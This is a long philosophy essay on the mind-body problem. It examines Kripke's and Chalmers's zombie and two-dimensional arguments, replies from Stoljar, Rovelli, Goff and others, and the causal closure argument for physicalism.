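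Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, explains why the identity of water with H2O, or of heat with molecular motion, has to be necessary. He calls terms such as "heat", "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" rigid designators, meaning that each names the same thing in every possible situation. If two rigid designators name one thing, there is no possible situation in which they name different things. "The inventor of bifocals", by contrast, is a description that different people might have fitted. Benjamin Franklin was both the first Postmaster General and the inventor of bifocals, but he could have held the post even if nobody had ever invented bifocals.

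A physicalist who identifies pain with C-fibre stimulation therefore cannot simply grant that either could have occurred without the other. Some physicalists try to grant that the brain state could have occurred without being a pain. They say it is a pain because of its causal role, which it could have lacked, just as Benjamin Franklin could have existed without inventing anything. Kripke calls this "self-evidently absurd", since it would mean that the very pain someone has now might have existed without being a mental state at all.

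Physicalists who identify pain with C-fibre stimulation have to explain why the two seem separable. When people seem to imagine water without H2O, or heat without molecular motion, the usual explanation is that they are imagining some other liquid in the lakes, or some other cause of the feeling of warmth, and misdescribing it. That explanation does not work for pain.

This explanation of the illusion relies on the sensation of warmth as an intermediary between heat and the person who notices it. There is no such intermediary between a pain and the person who has it. If a situation feels just like being in pain, the person in it is in pain. And if someone's C-fibres fire but it does not feel like pain, the firing has occurred without pain, which the physicalist says cannot happen.

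Kripke makes the point again by imagining God creating heat and pain. To create heat, God needs only to make molecules move fast enough. Creating animals that feel this motion as warmth is a further task, which we can mistake for turning the motion into heat. To create C-fibre stimulation, God needs only to make creatures with C-fibres and stimulate those fibres. But God would seem to have to do something more to make the creatures feel the stimulation as pain, rather than as a tickle, as warmth, or not at all. If something more is required, pain is not identical to C-fibre stimulation.

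Kripke was more cautious than many who use his argument. He admitted that he knew virtually nothing about C-fibres, and he wrote that the failure of the usual explanations was "no proof that no moves are available". If he was right, physicalists cannot explain why pain seems separable from C-fibre firing in the way we explain why heat seems separable from molecular motion. They may still have another explanation, and many have since looked for one in the special features of our concepts of experience.

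### The two-dimensional argument

Chalmers uses the example of water to defend the link between what we can conceive and what is possible. Suppose a world looks just like ours, but the liquid in its seas and taps is a different compound, XYZ. The question of whether "water is not H2O" is true there can be taken in two ways.

We can suppose that the XYZ world turns out to be our own. Chemists analyse what comes out of the tap, and it has been XYZ all along. We would then conclude that water is XYZ and not H2O, so the sentence comes out true. This is its primary reading. Or we can accept that our own taps run with H2O and treat the XYZ world as a way things might have gone. In that case we go on using "water" for the stuff that we call water here. The XYZ world contains only a look-alike, water is still H2O, and the sentence comes out false. This is its secondary reading. (Chalmers's own terms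 are "primary intension" and "secondary intension", and "two-dimensional" refers to the pair.)

Although "water is not H2O" is impossible on the secondary reading, it is true on the primary reading at some possible world, the one people have in mind when they conceive of water without H2O. Chalmers proposes that whatever is ideally conceivable is true, on its primary reading, at some possible world. Water is not a counterexample, since "water is not H2O" meets this condition, and neither is Fermat's theorem, since its denial is not ideally conceivable.

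Applied to zombies, the principle implies that "P without Q" is true in some possible world on the primary reading. That does not yet refute physicalism, which concerns the secondary reading. Physicalists claim that the actual physical facts, not just facts that would pass for them, could not have held without experience. Chalmers therefore has to ask whether the change of reading matters.

Chalmers argues that the two readings of Q do not differ. A liquid can look and taste like water without being water, but nothing can feel like pain without being pain, so "pain" applies to the same states on either reading. Robert Schroer has questioned this. Even if the two readings of "pain" do differ, Chalmers can set the word aside and consider the feeling by which we recognise pain. If a physical duplicate of our world could lack this feeling, physicalism would be false.

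The change of reading may matter for P. We learn what mass is from what it does, which is to resist acceleration and attract other mass. On the primary reading, "mass" applies to whatever property does these things. On the secondary reading, it may apply only to the property that does them in our world, whatever that property is like in itself. Some other property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", could then do everything in another world that mass does in ours, with the same equations and experimental results. P would be true of that world on the primary reading and false on the secondary one.

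Perhaps, then, the zombies that we conceive of are made of schmass. They would not strictly be physical duplicates of us, and physicalism would survive. But this would be so only if the inner nature of matter, and so the difference between mass and schmass, settles whether anybody feels anything, as Russellian monists think. The argument in its final form leaves room for them:

1. P without Q is ideally conceivable.
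2. If so, some possible world makes "P without Q" true on its primary reading.
3. If so, either some possible world makes it true on its secondary reading, or Russellian monism is true.
4. If some possible world makes it true on its secondary reading, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Chalmers seems to have changed his mind about how plausible this way out of the argument is. In 1996 he thought that an electron is whatever plays the part of an electron in physical theory, so we would call the zombies' particles electrons too, whatever their inner nature. In the later paper he finds it more plausible that the two readings of such words differ. He thought in 1996 that the question mattered little, since on either account physics does not reveal something about the world that God would have had to settle separately. An ordinary physicalist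 will probably agree with him and find this way out unattractive.

### Doubts about conceiving zombies

An analytic functionalist thinks "pain" means a state with a certain causal role. A zombie has states with all the same causal roles as ours, so on this view it is in pain by definition, and the idea of a zombie is as confused as that of a married bachelor. This is the a priori physicalist's reply, and its success depends mostly on whether experience can be defined by function, which Chalmers and Dennett dispute.

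The philosopher John Perry objects that people find zombies conceivable only because they already assume that experience has no effects. If pain makes us swear, a creature without pain should swear less. Chalmers points out that even a dualist like Descartes, who thinks that the mind moves the body, can conceive of a physical duplicate without a mind. The duplicate's behaviour would have large causal gaps, or something else would have to fill them, but both ideas are coherent. Many physicalists also think that zombies are conceivable even though they think that pain makes us swear.

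Others have argued that zombies are not positively conceivable. They point out that imagining a person's body is not enough, since conscious people have bodies too, and that we can't add any conscious state because zombies have none. This leaves it unclear what else we could imagine. Chalmers answers that we imagine the absence of consciousness, just as we can imagine a world without angels.

A more recent objection, which is harder to answer, comes from a physicalist. In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Yetter-Chappell argues that most other physicalists concede too much by accepting that zombies are conceivable, even though they think zombies impossible. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 138 philosophers of mind thought zombies either inconceivable or conceivable but impossible, and 66 per cent of them chose the second answer. If physicalism is true, Yetter-Chappell says, one could design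 a creature that knew, without observing the world, which experience was which brain state.

Yetter-Chappell starts with a computer that has two files. One completely describes an internal state, and the other contains only the state itself, as a sample. The computer's designers have wired it so that it can match the sample to the description. She then imagines a conscious creature built on the same plan, with complete knowledge of physics and an experience in place of the computer's internal state. The creature would judge straight away that this feeling is that brain state, and she argues that it would know this a priori. Since a statement is ideally conceivable only if no possible creature could refute it a priori, zombies would not be ideally conceivable. We would find them conceivable because our minds lack this wiring.

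A critic might say that the creature consults its own inner state, which is a kind of observation, so its knowledge is not a priori. A creature wired from birth to believe that water is H2O would not know chemistry a priori either. But the first creature does more than hold an inborn belief that happens to be true, because it checks the sample itself against the description.

She assumes physicalism in order to criticise other physicalists, so her argument does not show that physicalism is true. But it is also a problem for Chalmers. If she is right, zombies are ideally conceivable only if physicalism is false. In that case, someone who does not know whether physicalism is true cannot be sure that zombies are ideally conceivable, and so cannot use them to find out.

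### Brute necessities

A posteriori physicalists usually accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. To resist the two-dimensional argument, they have to deny that any possible world makes "P without Q" true, even on its primary reading. This is a stronger claim than anyone makes about water. When we conceive of water without H2O, we misdescribe a world that really is possible, but on this view no possible world corresponds to what we conceive of when we conceive of zombies.

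Chalmers calls such a truth a strong necessity. It is necessary on both readings, but no reasoning could establish it. Strong necessities would be brute facts about which worlds are possible, and he finds such facts bizarre, though we may have to accept brute facts about our own world. He also argues that we could never discover a strong necessity, since observation only informs us about our own world. He thinks positing one is no better justified than claiming that it is metaphysically impossible for a stone to rise when released. He suspects that the only motive for believing in a strong necessity in this case is to save materialism.

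The complaint about evidence is weaker than it looks, because no observation could show that every conceivable world is possible either. Chalmers thinks this principle is a priori, and defends it by explaining what we need the notion of possibility for. Physicalists can also say that they posit no brute necessity. They posit an identity between pain and a brain process, on ordinary scientific evidence, and every identity of this kind is necessary. Whether the identity needs explaining is a separate question that is important for the no-gap reply.

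Physicalists would have an easier time if there were clear examples of strong necessities elsewhere. A possible example is God's existence, if some theists are right that an all-knowing being exists in every possible world but that pure reasoning cannot prove it. A godless world would then be impossible, yet we could conceive of it without misdescribing anything. Chalmers rejects the theology and adds that it would not help physicalists anyway. If it were true, the physical truths could not hold without God, but nobody would conclude that God is physical. This kind of necessity can connect two quite different things, so a physicalist needs more than the claim that brains necessarily come with experience.

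Mathematics may supply better counterexamples, if there are mathematical truths that no reasoning could reach. Chalmers admits that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms do not settle, is among the more serious challenges. But he points out that it threatens at most the claim that whatever we cannot refute is possible. His argument needs only the claim that whatever we can positively imagine is possible, and nobody can positively imagine a situation in which a mathematical truth of this kind is false.

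In *The Necessity of Conceivability*, Sophie Allen and Javier Cumpa question whether Chalmers's principle that conceivability is a sure guide to possibility fits with the rest of his view. He holds that things might have had different causal powers and that the laws of nature might have been different. Allen and Cumpa argue that conceivability can be a sure guide only if it works necessarily. If it works only contingently, even an ideal reasoner could go wrong, and the conceivability of zombies would not show that they are possible.

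The principle that whatever is conceivable is possible, which Chalmers uses to argue against physicalism, can also be used to argue for it. It seems conceivable that physicalism is true, in other words that P makes Q necessary. If so, then by this principle it is possible that P makes Q necessary. On the usual logic of possibility, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. So P makes Q necessary, and zombies are impossible.

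Chalmers replies that the truth of physicalism is not conceivable in the sense that he needs. We may be unable to refute it at first sight, but many people have found it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process. He concedes that he cannot use this difficulty as a premise against physicalism, and says that physicalists cannot simply assume that they have imagined it either. That seems fair, but the argument then depends on whether a zombie world or a world in which physicalism is true would still be conceivable after perfect reasoning. They cannot both be, and the principle that the conceivable is possible does not help anyone decide which one is.

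### Whether the argument begs the question

In *Why are We Still Being Hornswoggled?*, Glenn Carruthers and Elizabeth Schier (2017) follow Dennett and Patricia Churchland in holding that every argument for a hard phenomenon assumes what it is meant to prove. By a hard phenomenon they mean consciousness conceived as something nobody could explain, even in principle, by the structure and function of mental states. They think most materialists are drawn to at least one of the intuitions behind dualism and try to accommodate it when they should deny it. As a result, Carruthers and Schier say, the debate has reached a stalemate over a question we should ignore.

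In his May 2026 essay *There Is No ‘Hard Problem Of Consciousness’*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli makes a similar charge about zombies in particular. He says that his physically identical twin would be exactly like him, including in experience, and that only someone who already believes that something non-physical is going on could tell the two apart.

This charge does not hold when the argument is directed at certain opponents. Many philosophers think zombies are conceivable but not possible, and they evidently don't need to believe in anything non-physical before they can conceive of one. Since they accept the premise that zombies are conceivable, they have to find fault with the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible. The zombie argument is therefore a proper argument against them, whether or not it succeeds.

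The charge of begging the question has more force when the zombie argument is used against an a priori physicalist, who thinks that "pain" is a word for a functional state. The claim that zombies are conceivable is just the denial of this. Using a premise that an opponent rejects is not a fallacy, but it gives the opponent no reason to change their mind. Chalmers had admitted as much about his dispute with Dennett, but he thought the complaint applied to both sides, since almost all the arguments he could find for the claim that functions are all there is to explain assumed it at some point.

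### A zombie would be just as convinced

A zombie would say that it was in pain and, if asked, that it was sure. A zombie philosopher would write papers about the hard problem. Rovelli thinks that this makes the argument "self-defeating". When he looks into his own mind, physical processes in his brain convince him that he is conscious. The same processes would convince his zombie twin, who would be mistaken. Rovelli therefore asks how he can trust his conviction that he has some non-physical experience, when he would be just as convinced without it.

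Chalmers had put almost the same problem to himself thirty years earlier, in a chapter of *The Conscious Mind* on what he calls the paradox of phenomenal judgement. He uses "judgement" for what he and his zombie twin have in common, the functional state that leads both of them to say "I am in pain", leaving aside any feeling that goes with it. If physical events have only physical causes, then the firing of nerve cells explains why he makes the judgement, and nobody who gives the explanation has to mention pain. The same goes for the movements of his fingers as he typed the book. The objection can then go like this:

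1. A person and the person's zombie twin make the same judgements about their experience, by the same mechanisms in the brain.
2. The zombie's judgements are false, and nothing justifies them.
3. If only the mechanism behind a judgement can justify it, nothing justifies the person's judgements either.
4. So the person does not know that there is any experience, which is where the argument for dualism began.

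Chalmers accepts the first two steps but denies that only the mechanism counts. He holds that the pain itself justifies someone's belief that they are in pain. Anyone who has an experience already stands in a close relation to it, which he calls acquaintance. This relation comes before any belief about the experience and provides the evidence for that belief. He contrasts this with knowledge of the outside world. If I believe that John is in the pool, my belief depends on a chain of causes between John and me, and that chain could have broken down while everything seemed the same to me. But if my pain were missing, things would not seem the same to me.

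Chalmers argues that a person's experience is evidence for their belief that they are conscious. The zombie lacks this evidence, so its belief has less support, even though it says all the same things. One objection is that the person would have held the belief even without the experience. Chalmers replies "So what?", because a belief can have good evidence in one case even if someone might have held it without evidence in another.

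Chalmers considered a simpler account than acquaintance, on which our judgements about experience are justified because they are reliable. In our world, people who judge that they are in pain usually are, whereas zombies who make the same judgement never are. He rejected this account because he thinks we are certain that we are conscious, and a merely reliable link could never make us certain. Tim Bayne argues in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments* that acquaintance does not secure this certainty either. If Bayne is right, Chalmers loses his reason for preferring acquaintance, but perhaps not his answer to Rovelli, since reliability would be enough to put a person in a better position than a zombie.

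Katalin Balog's variation on the objection is that zombie philosophers could give the zombie argument themselves. They would wrongly conclude that physicalism is false, since it is true in their world. Balog infers that the argument must also be flawed when we give it. Chalmers replies that it has an unstated premise, that somebody is conscious, which is true when we say it and false when zombies do. On this view, zombies who denied that anyone in their world was conscious would be right.

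Rovelli also makes the argument easier to attack by asking how he can be sure of a non-physical experience. The argument starts from the fact that a stubbed toe hurts, which Rovelli does not deny, and reaches the claim that the hurting is non-physical only at the end. "Self-defeating" therefore seems too strong. But the paradox remains. If Chalmers is right about physics, the pain in someone's toe plays no part in explaining why they say that it hurts, and the two match only because a law happens to link brains with experience. Acquaintance gives the speaker a reason to believe what they say, but it does not explain why they came to say it. The same question has come up again in the dispute with illusionists, where *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* also appeals to acquaintance.

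Chalmers admits that this is strange, but thinks we can accept a strange conclusion if the argument for it is good. A reader may reasonably take the strangeness as a reason to look for a false premise. Chalmers adds that physicalists who find zombies conceivable have much the same problem, because they too can explain everything we say about pain without mentioning the pain. The problem doesn't arise for physicalists who deny that zombies are conceivable.

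### Which premise physicalists reject

A priori physicalists must reject the claim that zombies are conceivable. They must hold that someone who knew all the physical facts and reasoned well enough would see that the idea of a zombie is contradictory, because being in pain involves nothing that a zombie lacks. Mysterians also reject the claim, but they can allow that zombies seem conceivable to humans and perhaps always will. They must say that a better mind would find the flaw in the idea, though they have not yet been able to suggest what it might be.

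A posteriori physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable, but must deny that it follows that they are possible. If Chalmers is right, the comparison with water does not justify this denial, because the comparison is compatible with his repaired principle. They need either a strong necessity or an explanation of why the principle fails for experience when it holds for everything else.

A Russellian monist who wants to be a physicalist can keep both premises. On this view, a physical duplicate of a conscious being must share the inner nature of its matter as well as its structure, and the zombies we conceive of share only its structure.

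Illusionists can reject the argument's usually unstated premise that somebody has the kind of experience that zombies lack. They think we are like the zombies, sincerely reporting such experience without having it.

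## The case that there is no metaphysical gap

Finding a fault in the zombie argument would protect physicalism from one attack, but the no-gap reply also has to claim that experience is physical. Rovelli makes this claim in the same May 2026 essay in which he attacks the zombie argument. He thinks consciousness is hard to understand because, like a thunderstorm, it is a very complicated natural phenomenon. He does not expect physics to explain it directly. His bicycle obeys the laws of particle physics, but when it breaks down he asks a mechanic. In his view, people who talk about emotions are describing physical processes and leaving out most of the detail, just as they can talk about a kitchen table without mentioning its atoms. He also keeps the word "soul". He thinks learning how the brain works will no more make the soul unreal than learning that the Earth turns made sunsets unreal.

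Rovelli says the hard problem arises only for people who assume from the start that a metaphysical gap separates mind and body.

### Whether Chalmers assumes the gap

Chalmers argues for a metaphysical gap rather than assuming one, so his case for dualism is not circular in that way. In the first premise of the argument's general form, he claims only a gap in what we can deduce or explain. In the second, he claims that this gap implies a metaphysical one, and he defends that step at length with his two readings of "water is not H2O". He also says he hoped for a long time that ordinary physical explanation would work for experience. He does take for granted that experience needs explaining in addition to the functions, but so do a posteriori physicalists, who deny that there is a metaphysical gap.

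The charge fits C. D. Broad better. In the 1920s he argued that a "mathematical archangel" who knew everything about the atoms in ammonia could not deduce what ammonia smells like. Chalmers points out that Broad never considers whether the archangel might be unable to deduce the smell even though there is no gap in the world.

Rovelli may be making the subtler point that people who treat science as a description of the world from outside have already separated the observer from the world, so they should not be surprised to find a gap between the two later. This criticism depends on his view of perspectives, which needs testing separately.

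### What we would know if we understood the brain

Rovelli cannot make sense of the explanatory gap. He says that believing in it means believing something about what we would understand if we understood a thing we do not understand, and he asks how anybody can know that now.

We can sometimes know in advance what a field will not explain. The geometry of the next century will not give the price of a triangular field, because geometry is not about prices. Chalmers makes the same kind of prediction about physics. When physicalists point out that physics is unfinished, he replies that we need to know only what kind of description physicists give. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new dynamics, but nothing of another kind. A future physics might include consciousness itself among its basic ingredients, but that would not help a physicalist. His prediction therefore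 rests on a view about what physical descriptions can contain and on the claim that experience is not a matter of structure and dynamics, rather than on a guess about how neuroscience will turn out.

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar explains a more exact argument from ignorance in *epistemic consciousness*, an interview with Richard Marshall. He imagines intelligent slugs living on a mosaic of triangular tiles and tiles shaped like slices of pie. Some of the slices fit together into circles. The slugs can detect triangles and circles, but not the slices. They can see that no arrangement of triangles makes a circle, so a slug philosopher might well conclude that circles are something over and above the tiles. The philosopher would be wrong only in thinking that the slugs knew about every kind of tile.

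Stoljar hypothesizes that, like the slugs, we do not know about some kind of non-experiential fact that is relevant to experience. He then asks what "all the physical facts" means when somebody claims to conceive of a zombie.

- If the phrase includes the unknown facts, nobody can conceive of a zombie in the relevant sense, because to conceive of something one has to know what it would take for it to be true.
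- If the phrase leaves them out, the argument shows at most that experience could come apart from the physical facts we know about, and not from all of them.

Unlike McGinn, Stoljar does not say that we will never learn the missing facts, and he does not need to predict what neuroscientists will find. His argument is therefore stronger than Rovelli's question of how anyone can be sure that the gap would remain, because it explains how a particular kind of ignorance would make there appear to be a gap.

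Chalmers's answer applies to Stoljar too. If every physical fact concerns structure and dynamics, we already know what kind of fact is missing and why it will not help. Stoljar replies that "structure" has many meanings, and that the objection fails on each relevant one. He also considers whether physical truths are objective and truths about experience subjective, so that someone could understand the physical truths without understanding the truths about experience. He says that may be so, but it does not follow that the physical truths could be true and the truths about experience false.

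*Ignorance and Imagination*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Stoljar's book of the same name, describes his example. Someone who has no concept of pain can understand "John is a number" but not "John is not in pain", yet the first guarantees the second. The reviewer accepts the point but doubts that it helps, because the example shows how a truth can rule out pain, while Stoljar needs truths that guarantee it. Stoljar also expects the missing facts to be fairly ordinary, like those scientists have discovered before. The more ordinary they are, the harder it is to see how learning them could make zombies inconceivable.

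Rovelli had earlier defended a related idea, that what we can conceive depends on our concepts, which keep changing and are sometimes wrong. In *Putting Consciousness First*, a set of replies to critics, Goff agrees about concepts such as time, space and solidity, but makes an exception for experience. He thinks we know that we have experience, and that it involves qualities, with more certainty than we know any scientific fact. This seems to prove less than Goff wants, because a person can be certain that a toe aches without being certain that the ache is not a brain process, just as people in 1750 could be certain that a glass held water without knowing what water is made of.

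The argument from ignorance is a good reason not to be confident of dualism but little reason to believe physicalism, because it leaves open what the missing facts are like. Stoljar treats Russell's view that physicists do not know the inner nature of matter as one version of the ignorance hypothesis, though not the most plausible one.

### Two perspectives on one event

On Rovelli's account, an experience is a single brain event that appears one way to the brain it happens in and another way to anyone examining that brain. When someone sees red, the process affects their own brain differently from how it affects a neuroscientist, and Rovelli says it would be strange if it did not. He also denies that the neuroscientist's account is the basic one, because all knowledge belongs to some creature inside the world. The scientific account is therefore also from a particular perspective, and subjectivity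 is "just a special case of a perspective".

One argument for dualism fails because two people can know about the same thing in different ways. A person in pain does not need a scan to know about it, whereas a neuroscientist has to rely on outward evidence. They could still know about the same thing, just as someone in a kitchen and someone across the street have very different views of the same house.

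However, the house has no view, and Rovelli needs to explain why the brain does. He says that a brain process affects the brain it happens in differently from how it affects things outside. But boiling also affects a kettle differently from how it affects a thermometer across the room. If having a perspective requires no more than this, every physical system has one, and we still need to know why the brain's perspective is felt when the kettle's, presumably, is not. If having a perspective means that there is something it is like to be the system, the kettle probably has none, but then saying that the brain has a perspective is only saying that it has experience.

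Goff raised this difficulty about a proposal Rovelli had made earlier, in *Relations and Panpsychism* (2021). Rovelli had long defended an interpretation of quantum mechanics on which a physical system has properties only in relation to other systems. He suggested that this interpretation gave some support to panpsychism, the view that every physical system has some form of consciousness, but removed much of the motivation for its stronger forms. In passages in Closer To Truth's *Rovelli's Relational Physics*, he calls physical reality "perspectival reality" and says this makes the difference between the mental and the physical "much less dramatic". He sees no reason why perspectival reality should not be enough to account for stones, thunderstorms and thoughts.

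Goff replied that "perspective" has two meanings here. In relational quantum physics, saying that a system has a perspective means that the theory applies to systems only in relation to one another. A system could have a perspective in this sense without experiencing anything. Goff added that even if the proposal explained how there can be a subject of experience, it would not explain the qualities that the subject experiences, such as redness. The science writer George Musser objected that physics may well be relational but experience does not seem to be.

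Adlam (2024), in *The Combination Problem for Relational Quantum Mechanics*, compares Rovelli's interpretation with panpsychism, whose supporters have to explain how the consciousness of single particles combines into that of a human being. Anyone who uses the perspectives of particles to help explain a person's perspective also has to explain how the particles' perspectives combine to form it.

In the 2026 essay Rovelli no longer relies on quantum theory or offers a mild panpsychism. He now starts from the fact that knowers are part of the world they know. Goff's reply therefore does not answer the essay directly, but the two meanings of "perspective" remain. Rovelli could say that a brain differs from a kettle because it remembers, compares and keeps track of its own states. That would be a sensible answer that researchers could investigate, but it would explain the difference by the brain's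 organisation. Chalmers would ask why that organisation comes with experience, as he does about Baars's workspace. Rovelli thinks at least part of this demand is misplaced, since nobody has to explain why red looks red.

Rovelli's view differs somewhat from the physicalism that most of his allies defend. In a 2026 interview, Rovelli and Kip's *Carlo Rovelli takes aim at analytic philosophy's naive realism*, he says that the question of whether an electron is real is badly posed. He admires the Indian Buddhist philosopher Nagarjuna for the idea that it is meaningless to ask what the ground of everything is, whether the proposed answer is matter, consciousness or God. Ordinary physicalists think that the physical facts come first and fix the rest, whereas Rovelli thinks that neither a person's experience nor an outside account of it comes first. His position is in some tension with his confidence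 that the soul is not metaphysically different from the body, because if questions about ultimate reality have no meaning, it is hard to see how anyone could have discovered that there is no metaphysical gap.

### Gaps that closed

Rovelli appeals to history to explain why he finds his picture more credible than dualism. People once thought that the heavens differed in nature from the Earth, humans from animals, and living things from inanimate matter. They were wrong each time, and he concludes that apparent metaphysical gaps never turn out to be real.

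Chalmers had answered the comparison with life in the 1990s, when Dennett imagined a vitalist worrying about a "hard problem" of life. Vitalists believed that living things contain a vital spirit, something beyond ordinary matter. According to Chalmers, they believed this because they could not see how a merely physical system could perform functions such as growth, adaptation and reproduction. Once biologists began to explain how physical mechanisms perform these functions, vitalists no longer had this reason for their belief. No real vitalist, he says, asked why the functions were accompanied by life. Broad is a useful example because he was a vitalist who also thought that consciousness could not be explained mechanically. He held that being alive just means behaving in certain ways, but he did not think the same of being conscious.

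Heat and light are better cases for Rovelli's side, since their physical explanations leave out how heat feels and how light looks to us. But as Levine said of heat, this is the problem of experience again. Chalmers adds that physicists could reasonably put that problem off while they were explaining heat, but nobody can do so when explaining experience itself.

Stoljar has more telling precedents, because in these cases philosophers argued from principle that no physical account could succeed. Descartes, who knew nothing of computation, thought that no purely physical thing could use language intelligently. Broad, who did not know the quantum theory of chemical bonds, thought that the facts of chemistry were something over and above those of physics. Both cases are reasons to distrust confident arguments about what physics can never explain. Still, both concern what things do, so Chalmers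 can fit them into his account.

Not every gap in explanation has closed the way Rovelli's examples suggest, either. Nineteenth-century physicists failed to explain electricity and magnetism in mechanical terms, and James Clerk Maxwell and others eventually added electromagnetic charge and forces to the list of basic things. Chalmers proposes to do the same with experience. A physicalist can answer that charge became part of physics, but even so, the history gives little reason to expect that experience will turn out to be something already on the list.

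History therefore gives a modest reason to expect that experience, too, is part of the same nature as everything else. The reason is weaker because none of the earlier cases involved something that seemed to be more than its functions.

### The causal argument

Rovelli's arguments mostly count against confidence in a metaphysical gap. There is a more direct argument that experience is physical, and it starts from the ordinary belief that experiences make things happen. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* discusses a version that comes from David Papineau. In outline it runs:

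1. Experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of experiences are not always caused twice over.
4. So experiences are physical.

Suppose someone stubs a toe, and the pain makes them swear. Swearing is a physical movement, so by the second premise something physical was enough to cause it, in this case activity in the brain and the nerves to the muscles. If the pain was not part of this activity, the swearing had two causes, either of which would have been enough. That can happen, as when two snipers hit the same person at the same moment, but by the third premise it does not happen every time a pain makes somebody do something. So the pain must have been part of the physical cause.

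The argument does not rely on what we can imagine or deduce, so physicalists can use it whether or not they accept a conceptual gap. It also explains why someone might reasonably believe that pain is a brain process without seeing how it could be.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, the causal closure or completeness of physics. Scientists have not always accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short history, partly to answer the complaint that philosophers who believe it made up their minds in advance. The mechanistic physics of the seventeenth century allowed only a narrow range of things to cause physical effects. Early Newtonian physics allowed almost anything, so a mind could have exerted a force of its own. The discovery of the conservation of energy in the mid-nineteenth century narrowed the range again, and twentieth-century research on the workings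 of the body arguably narrowed it further. Philosophy of Brains' *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* reports Papineau's view that the evidence became overwhelming only in the middle of the twentieth century, and that this is why physicalism became the dominant view at about the same time.

The conservation of energy is not enough to prove the premise, since a special mental force could conserve energy just as gravity does. The physiological evidence therefore matters, and Goff doubts that it is good enough. He once accepted Papineau's argument that if the brain contained causes beyond ordinary physics and chemistry, someone would probably have found them by now. Talking to neuroscientists changed his mind. They know a great deal about the chemistry of nerve cells and a fair amount about what large parts of the brain do, but very little about how the cells produce what the large parts do.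 A single pixel in a standard brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons. When he wrote, researchers had mapped about 70 per cent of the connections in a maggot's brain, which he says has 10,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain.

Goff is right that nobody has traced every cause in the brain. But nobody has traced every cause in a thunderstorm either, and few people conclude that a new kind of cause may be at work there. Anyone who believes in special causes in the brain needs some evidence of them, unless the arguments about experience already provide it.

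Other objections concern the meaning of "cause". *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* uses cases of double prevention, in which one event brings about another by removing something that would have stopped it. When someone unbolts a door and it swings open, part of the cause is the absence of anything holding it shut. The paper argues that because absences can be causes, the laws of physics do not logically guarantee that every physical effect has a complete physical cause. It also raises the possibility that fundamental physics contains no causation, only equations relating one state to another. If so, the second premise would need restating, though it is not obvious that a dualist would gain anything.

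The exact wording of the premise also matters. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* argues that some forms of dualism are consistent with the strongest closure principles that anyone can plausibly defend. For example, suppose that the damage to the toe causes a non-physical pain and the pain causes the swearing. The swearing still has a sufficient physical cause, because the damage is physical and was enough to set off the whole sequence. Physicalists can rule this out by requiring a sufficient physical cause at every moment before the effect, including the moment of the pain, but they then need evidence for the stronger claim.

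### What it costs to reject a premise

Epiphenomenalists deny that experiences have physical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the causal argument applies directly only to things that do have such effects, and so not to numbers, for example. On the epiphenomenalist view, as in the zombie case, a pain never makes anyone do or say anything. Chalmers thinks the view survives this, because we only ever observe that certain experiences regularly come before certain actions, and we would observe the same if the brain caused both. He is more troubled by the luck the view requires. The laws linking brains to experiences might have been different while every physical event stayed the same, and then people would have said "that hurts" while feeling something else entirely. Leibniz went further and held that neither mind nor body affects the other, though the two stay coordinated.

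Interactionists accept that pain makes people swear, so they have to deny that physics is complete. Chalmers used to set their view aside, partly because of its conflict with physics, but now calls that objection "much too glib". On the standard formulation of quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a mixture of positions until someone measures it, and then it takes a single position. Physicists have no agreed definition of a measurement, so one could suppose that conscious observation causes the change. Chalmers remarks that philosophers reject interaction because of physics, while physicists reject this reading of quantum mechanics because it is dualistic. Interactionists still have a problem, because quantum mechanics gives exact probabilities for the outcomes, and experience would apparently have to disturb those probabilities to steer behaviour in any interesting way. Nobody has observed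 such a disturbance in a brain.

A dualist could accept both premises and say that the effects of pain always have two sufficient causes. Mendonça points out that this is uncomfortable because it would happen every time, not occasionally. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim ruled it out with a principle that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives in this form: no single event can have more than one sufficient cause at any given time. A dualist can reply that the double causation is no coincidence, because a law of nature makes the pain accompany the brain process. But the pain still contributes nothing, since the person would have sworn without it. Kim aimed his principle at fellow physicalists who think that mental states depend on brain states without being identical to them, so the causal argument may rule out some forms of physicalism too.

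Russellian monists can accept all the premises. In Goff's version, electric charge is itself a form of consciousness, so the effects physicists attribute to charge are effects of experience. He compares doing physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. On this view, the swearing has only one cause, which is both physical and made of experience. Russellian monists must claim either that there is something it is like to be an electron or that electrons have some unknown property from which experience can be made. Chalmers thinks the most serious difficulty is how countless tiny experiences could add up to a person's single, ordered experience. He sees no reason why they wouldn't form a "jagged collection of phenomenal spikes" instead.

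Someone who thinks the arguments for a metaphysical gap are strong enough can reject one of the three premises. For anyone less convinced, identifying pain with a brain process is the simplest way to keep all three.

### If experience is physical

If the causal argument succeeds, any world with all our physical facts also contains pain. Pain then causes people to swear in the same sense that a spark causes petrol to burn, and no extra law of nature is needed to link pain to the brain process.

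The meaning of "physical" in this conclusion is less clear. If it means whatever present-day physicists describe, the second premise is probably false, because present-day physics is incomplete. If it means whatever physicists will describe in the end, they may end up describing experience itself, and a dualist could accept the conclusion. This problem is known as Hempel's dilemma, after the philosopher Carl Hempel. Montero and Papineau discuss avoiding it by reading "physical" as "non-mental". The conclusion is then that whatever has non-mental effects is itself non-mental, which for pain presumably means that its ultimate ingredients are not mental. This would exclude Goff's kind of Russellian monism, but only if there is evidence that the ultimate causes of what we do are non-mental, and Goff will say that physicists have studied only how those causes behave. Stoljar doubts that any version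 of physicalism is both true and deserving of the name.

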